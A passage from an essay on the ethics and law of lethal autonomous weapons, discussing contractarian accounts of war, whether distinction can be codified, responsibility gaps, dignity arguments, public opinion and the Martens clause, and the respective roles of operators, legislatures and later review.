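Benbaji and Statman argue that the laws of war meet all three conditions. States need obedient armies to deter attack, so they let soldiers on both sides fight without first checking that the war is just. They also forbid both sides to target civilians. A soldier who accepts this role gives up his right not to be attacked by enemy soldiers, much as a boxer gives up his right not to be hit. Benbaji and Statman extend this to conscripts, comparing them to a man who enters the ring only because he needs money to save his child, but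 who still cannot complain when his opponent hits him.

If Benbaji and Statman are right, enemy soldiers are parties to the contract after all. The family beside the launcher is a harder case, because none of them enlisted. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *War by Agreement*, Benbaji and Statman think citizens authorise their state to waive their right not to be killed as a side effect of an attack, in return for protection from deliberate attack. The reviewer objects that people can go along with a dictator's laws without authorising him to give up their right to life. An earlier critique, *Benbaji on killing in war and 'the war convention'* (2010), calls the idea that states could waive their citizens' rights "untenable" and denies that soldiers on the just side have accepted the bargain.

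Consent through a state can also leave civilians with less protection than they would want. In *Contractarianism and Emergency*, Benbaji interprets the laws of war as an actual agreement that, in an emergency, exempts states from the ban on directly attacking civilians, and a family might reasonably question what it received in return for that exemption.

Autonomous weapons would have trouble meeting the three conditions. Suppose only country A has armed drones, and a treaty permitting them is expected to save 500 of A's soldiers in a war with country B but result in 200 more deaths among B's civilians. Fewer people would die overall, but the treaty would fail the test of mutual benefit because B's civilians would only lose. It might pass if both countries had the drones and each expected to lose fewer of its own people. The condition of actuality is not currently met, because the United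 Nations talks have not produced binding rules specific to these weapons.

Existing law requires somebody to distinguish fighters from civilians in each attack, even if that law already covers every weapon. Benbaji and Statman's theory relies on that person too. In their theory, soldiers may leave it to politicians to decide whether the war is just, but they remain responsible for how they fight. Benbaji and Statman also think that an executioner who knows the prisoner is innocent ought to refuse to kill him. So even if the contract is valid, it needs people who can apply its terms and sometimes decline to act.

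### Can anyone write distinction as a rule?

Public control works through rules made in advance. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman wants democratic control over the decision to fight, but she argues that the distinction between combatants and civilians cannot be turned into the kind of rule a machine needs. She made this argument at the UN talks in 2016 and repeats it in her chapter in Bächle and Bareis's collection.

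A programmer would need a definition of a civilian, and the law does not provide a usable one. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions essentially defines a civilian as a person who is not a combatant. An infrared sensor may detect a human, but not whether that person is wounded or surrendering. Uniforms would help, but fighters in many current wars do not wear them. An army can compare people with a database of faces or a profile of suspicious behaviour, but both methods produce false matches.

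Suchman builds on the old point that rules cannot foresee every case. Whoever writes an order leaves it vague and relies on the soldier to judge on the spot what it requires. "Do not attack anyone who is surrendering" is a good rule for people because they can recognise a surrender of a kind they have never seen before, such as a man waving his shirt from a window. Suchman thinks a machine would need an unambiguous statement of the conditions for each action. It can be reliable only where engineers can specify and stabilise its surroundings, and an enemy in war tries to upset their assumptions. She concludes that autonomous weapons that target people would break the law and that states should prohibit them.

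Progress in AI has weakened one step of this argument, the assumption that designers would have to spell out the conditions. That was reasonable in 2016, but AI models have since learned to follow loosely worded instructions and to describe scenes for which nobody wrote a rule. A model shown the man with the rifle and the goats might well suggest that he is guarding them. Suchman anticipated part of this reply, noting that learning systems still depend on the data they were given, while the situations people face are open-ended. That difference is real but shrinks as models learn from more varied data.

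Two of her other points are still strong. The first is that enemies will try to deceive the model, for example by faking a surrender, and it may then treat real surrenders as fake. The second is that the burden of proof falls on those who want the weapon. A model that judges most videos correctly in a laboratory may fail in smoke or dust. The claim that distinction cannot be codified has therefore become a weaker one, that nobody has shown machines can apply it reliably in combat, and new evidence could overturn that.

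However, better models would not make public control a substitute for judgement. If a drone could recognise an unfamiliar kind of surrender, it would be exercising the judgement that the operator exercises now, and the public would still have contributed only the general rule.

### Where an attack needs little judgement

Some weapons need much less of this ability. Suchman sets aside defences that react to an unambiguous signal from an uncrewed object posing an imminent threat. According to Williams, critics of autonomous weapons usually exempt systems such as Phalanx, the gun that protects ships from missiles, because the surroundings are simple and the target is a munition, so nobody in it could surrender. He adds that a computer might have more freedom against missiles on the high seas than over a city, where debris and stray rounds can hit people.

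A simple setting is not enough if the target is a person. South Korea has placed guard robots in the demilitarised zone on its border with the North, and Williams lists them among the systems that can already select and engage targets. The zone is closed to the public, so a robot could treat anybody who enters it as an enemy. But some North Korean soldiers have crossed it to defect.

The philosopher Seumas Miller goes further than Suchman and accepts some automatic attacks on crewed aircraft. In an example from Miller (2025), a squadron attacks a warship in a theatre of war with no civilians present. There are too many aircraft for the crew to deal with one by one. If 40 approached and the crew had two minutes, it could spend only three seconds on each. But the commander can still judge whether the ship is under attack, and can stop the automatic system before or during its response. Miller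 thinks no separate moral judgement about each aircraft is necessary.

He accepts that the system might shoot down an ally's aircraft. The crew also has to be right that no civilians are present. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and killed all 290 people on board. The disaster is a reason not to assume that the sky over a warship is simple, but it gives little support to human judgement, since people decided to fire.

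Public control could replace much of the human judgement in using a ship's defences. A legislature could approve the types of target, the area and the conditions for switching the system on. The captain would then decide whether those conditions were met and could shut the system down.

Miller's most difficult example is a suicide pilot about to drop a massively destructive bomb on a city. Shooting him down will kill some people nearby, and nobody has time to judge reliably whether the system has identified him correctly. Miller regards this as a true dilemma whose answer may vary, and thinks commanders should plan for it beforehand. This is probably the best case for public deliberation about lethal force. If no one can judge at the moment of attack, the only human judgement available is one people made earlier, and there is a good argument for making it openly. But they would be choosing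 a policy for such emergencies, and the machine would still have to identify when one was happening.

### Who is responsible for a wrongful death

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described what he called a responsibility gap. If a machine learns from experience, its makers and users may be unable to predict what it will do, so it seems unfair to hold them responsible for its actions. In 2007 Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons, using the example of an autonomous weapon that kills people who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned that it was unpredictable, the commander did not choose those targets, and it makes no sense to punish a machine. Sparrow thought a war could not be just unless somebody was responsible for such deaths, so he concluded that using the weapon would be wrong.

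Keeping a person in the loop can make the wrong person responsible for an attack. Ethik und Militär's *Humanity in War?* concludes that the last human involved would normally be criminally responsible under German law and under the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court. Pressing the button is enough to count as a cause of the death, and the operator may have acted intentionally even if she had neither the time nor the means to check the machine's suggestion. She may hesitate to overrule the machine because she would have to explain herself if it turned out to be right. The article therefore proposes that courts hold operators responsible only if they had effective control. That would be fairer to the operator, but if she is innocent because the army gave her only 20 seconds, someone above her has to answer for that arrangement.

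Miller replies to Sparrow that several people can be responsible together. He describes a soldier who sees a man digging and suspects that he is burying a bomb. A drone sends back close-up pictures, analysts confirm the suspicion, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. Each of them knowingly does one part of a task whose goal they share. Miller concludes that each is responsible for the man's death, jointly with the others, and that sharing the responsibility does not relieve any of them of it.

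The same reasoning applies to an autonomous weapon. If politicians and commanders deploy it when they know, or should know, that it is unpredictable, they are morally responsible for the harm that results. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share the responsibility. The weapon itself has none, because it cannot act for moral reasons. Miller states flatly in an April 2025 policy note, *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, that there is no gap in moral responsibility, even if there is one in law. In the article that followed in October, he says only that there is "arguably" none.

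Miller would close the legal gap by redesigning jobs. An army could make analysts formally responsible for checking targets independently, and commanders responsible for deciding when a system may run without someone approving each target. It could then discipline or prosecute anyone who failed in these duties. He would also consider making a whole unit criminally liable when many of its members each contributed a little to a very bad outcome, with commanders punished more heavily than their subordinates.

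This answer is convincing when leaders gamble with a weapon they do not understand, but less convincing when they have been careful. If good tests show that a drone picks a wrong target once in 1,000 attacks, and a commander accepts that risk for an important mission, he is responsible for accepting it. It is less clear that he is responsible for a particular farmer's death in the way a soldier who carelessly shot the farmer would be. Sparrow could say that this is the gap in responsibility. Miller could reply that commanders have always accepted such risks, because some artillery shells land in the wrong place.

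Joint responsibility also depends on what people knew and wanted. An engineer who trained a general image-recognition model may never have imagined it being used in a weapon. Legislators who voted for a cap on civilian deaths would be easier to hold responsible, since they knew the drones would kill some civilians. But many countries protect legislators from prosecution for their votes. Public approval can therefore make more people morally responsible without adding anyone a court could punish.

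### Which weapons Miller would prohibit

Miller would ban any weapon that people cannot override once they have activated it. He would also ban autonomous weapons with nuclear warheads, because a mistake could start a nuclear war. He rejects police use of autonomous weapons in peacetime. Where a weapon with a human in the loop can do the job, he thinks armies should prefer it to one with a human on the loop.

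Miller does not object to every weapon that learns or selects its own targets. In his policy note, he suggests that a small drone might be justified in trench warfare that civilians have long since left, if it has a short range and cannot update what it has learned while on a mission. He mentions Ukraine's defence against Russia as a cause important enough to count in favour of using one. Many of the weapons he might accept would be autonomous by the Pentagon's definition, but he uses the word only for weapons that nobody can override.

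One obvious reason to design a weapon without an override is that an enemy can jam the radio link, though Miller says it is very difficult to see why anyone would design one. Suchman cites an American defence official who imagined a well-tested robot in a battle zone with its communications cut, and asked whether it should then decide by itself to fire. Under Miller's ban, the robot would have to hold its fire. Any enemy could then disarm it by jamming the link, so armies would be under strong pressure to break the ban.

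### Dignity and the number of deaths

The argument from human dignity is separate from the question of responsibility. In 2012 the philosopher Peter Asaro argued that people have a duty not to delegate the decision to kill, because the victim is owed human consideration of whether this killing is justified. A year later Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued that machines should not have the power of life and death over people. Williams summarises the view as a belief that only a natural intelligence may exercise such authority, however accurate the computer is. Ethik und Militär reports another wording of the argument, that the victim becomes "a mere statistical variable" in the weapon's calculations.

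Critics reply that war rarely offers this kind of respect. An artillery crew may kill people it never sees, and a soldier who hates his victims may consider them very closely. Somebody chooses to launch an autonomous weapon, just as somebody chooses to fire a shell at a particular place, so supporters of the dignity argument can't separate the two cases by pointing to a human choice. The difference is how much the person choosing knows about the people who will be killed, and a drone operator with 20 seconds to decide may not know much more than a commander who launches an autonomous weapon over a known enemy trench.

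If the dignity argument is sound, it is a stronger objection to public control than to a hurried operator. Voters decide about categories of people without considering any individual, and improving the voting procedure would not change that.

The argument is also hard to maintain if machines would save many lives. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that robots could obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they do not need to shoot first to protect themselves and do not act out of fear or revenge. Miller objects that robots can only follow physical stand-ins for moral principles, such as an instruction to fire at armed two-legged objects in light blue uniforms with no other two-legged objects nearby. He doubts that anyone will find stand-ins that match the judgement of competent soldiers.

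Miller's objection does not refute Arkin. A machine need not understand why killing civilians is wrong in order to kill fewer of them than the soldiers it would replace, who are sometimes exhausted or terrified. Comparing the two requires measurements in similar conditions and must include the number of attacks. Suppose soldiers wrongly kill a civilian in 4 of every 100 attacks and drones in only 2. If the drones are so cheap and safe for their owners that the army carries out 300 attacks instead of 100, civilian deaths rise from 4 to 6. An operator cannot prevent this, because each attack may look reasonable, but a legislature could by limiting the total number of attacks.

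### Public opinion and the Martens clause

In polls that Ipsos ran in more than 25 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, about six in ten people opposed autonomous weapons. But opposition depends on the scenario. In survey experiments published in 2016, Michael Horowitz found that Americans were more willing to support the weapons when told that other countries or armed groups were developing them. Answers to a general question about killer robots may therefore be weak evidence of what the same people would think of a ship's missile defence, or of a drone that searches a city for fighters.

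Such opinions could matter legally because of the Martens clause, which dates from the Hague Convention of 1899 and appears in the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Where no treaty covers a case, the clause keeps people under the protection of established custom, the principles of humanity and "the dictates of public conscience". Opponents of autonomous weapons argue that widespread revulsion is evidence of what the public conscience requires. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause can prohibit a weapon by itself or only helps courts interpret other rules.

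A poll is weak evidence of conscience if adding a sentence about foreign rivals changes the result. Agreement that lasted for years, across many countries and several wordings of the question, would be better evidence. The clause has an advantage over a national vote because it does not limit the public to citizens of the attacking country. Under the clause, public revulsion might help to protect the family beside the launcher, but public support for an attack could not make it lawful to target them.

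### Secrecy and speed

Unlike speed, which mainly weakens the operator's control, secrecy mainly weakens the public's. Citizens cannot judge a weapon if its tests and targeting rules are classified, and they cannot find out whether the army followed a limit if it does not publish the results of its attacks. Some secrets are legitimate, because an enemy who knew which features a drone uses to recognise a vehicle could disguise his own. Figures on overall error rates and civilian deaths would be much less useful to him, so a legislature could require the army to publish those and let a few legislators examine the rest.

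A faster attack leaves the operator less time to think but does not shorten the years a country spends developing the weapon. Suchman points out that faster weapons create a demand for still more automation, because each side has to keep up with the other. A legislature can resist that demand more easily than an operator in the middle of a battle. The legislature would lose that advantage if the army could change the drone's software every week without new approval.

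The table compares what an operator, public rules and later review can contribute.

| Task | Operator during the attack | Public rules and approval | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the missions that machines may carry out | Can only refuse a particular mission | Yes, if the public knows enough about the weapon | Can show that the choice was a mistake |
| Limit the total risk to civilians | No, because she sees only her own attacks | Yes, though the civilians may have no vote | Can measure the harm and trigger a suspension |
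| Notice a surrender or a child who has just appeared | Yes, with enough time and a clear picture | No | No |
| Stop a weapon that malfunctions | Yes, if the radio link works | Can require an override | Only before the next attack |
| Answer for an unlawful death | Yes, if she had effective control | Legislators answer to voters, but rarely to a court | Can establish who was responsible |
| Find a fault that affects many attacks | Rarely | Can require the army to keep records | Yes, with access to the records and the sites |

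Public rules and later review can perform most of these tasks, several of them better than an operator can, but neither can detect a surrender as it happens. If no operator has time to detect it either, the army must rely on the machine to do so or call off the attack. A legislature can decide in advance which of these the army should do.
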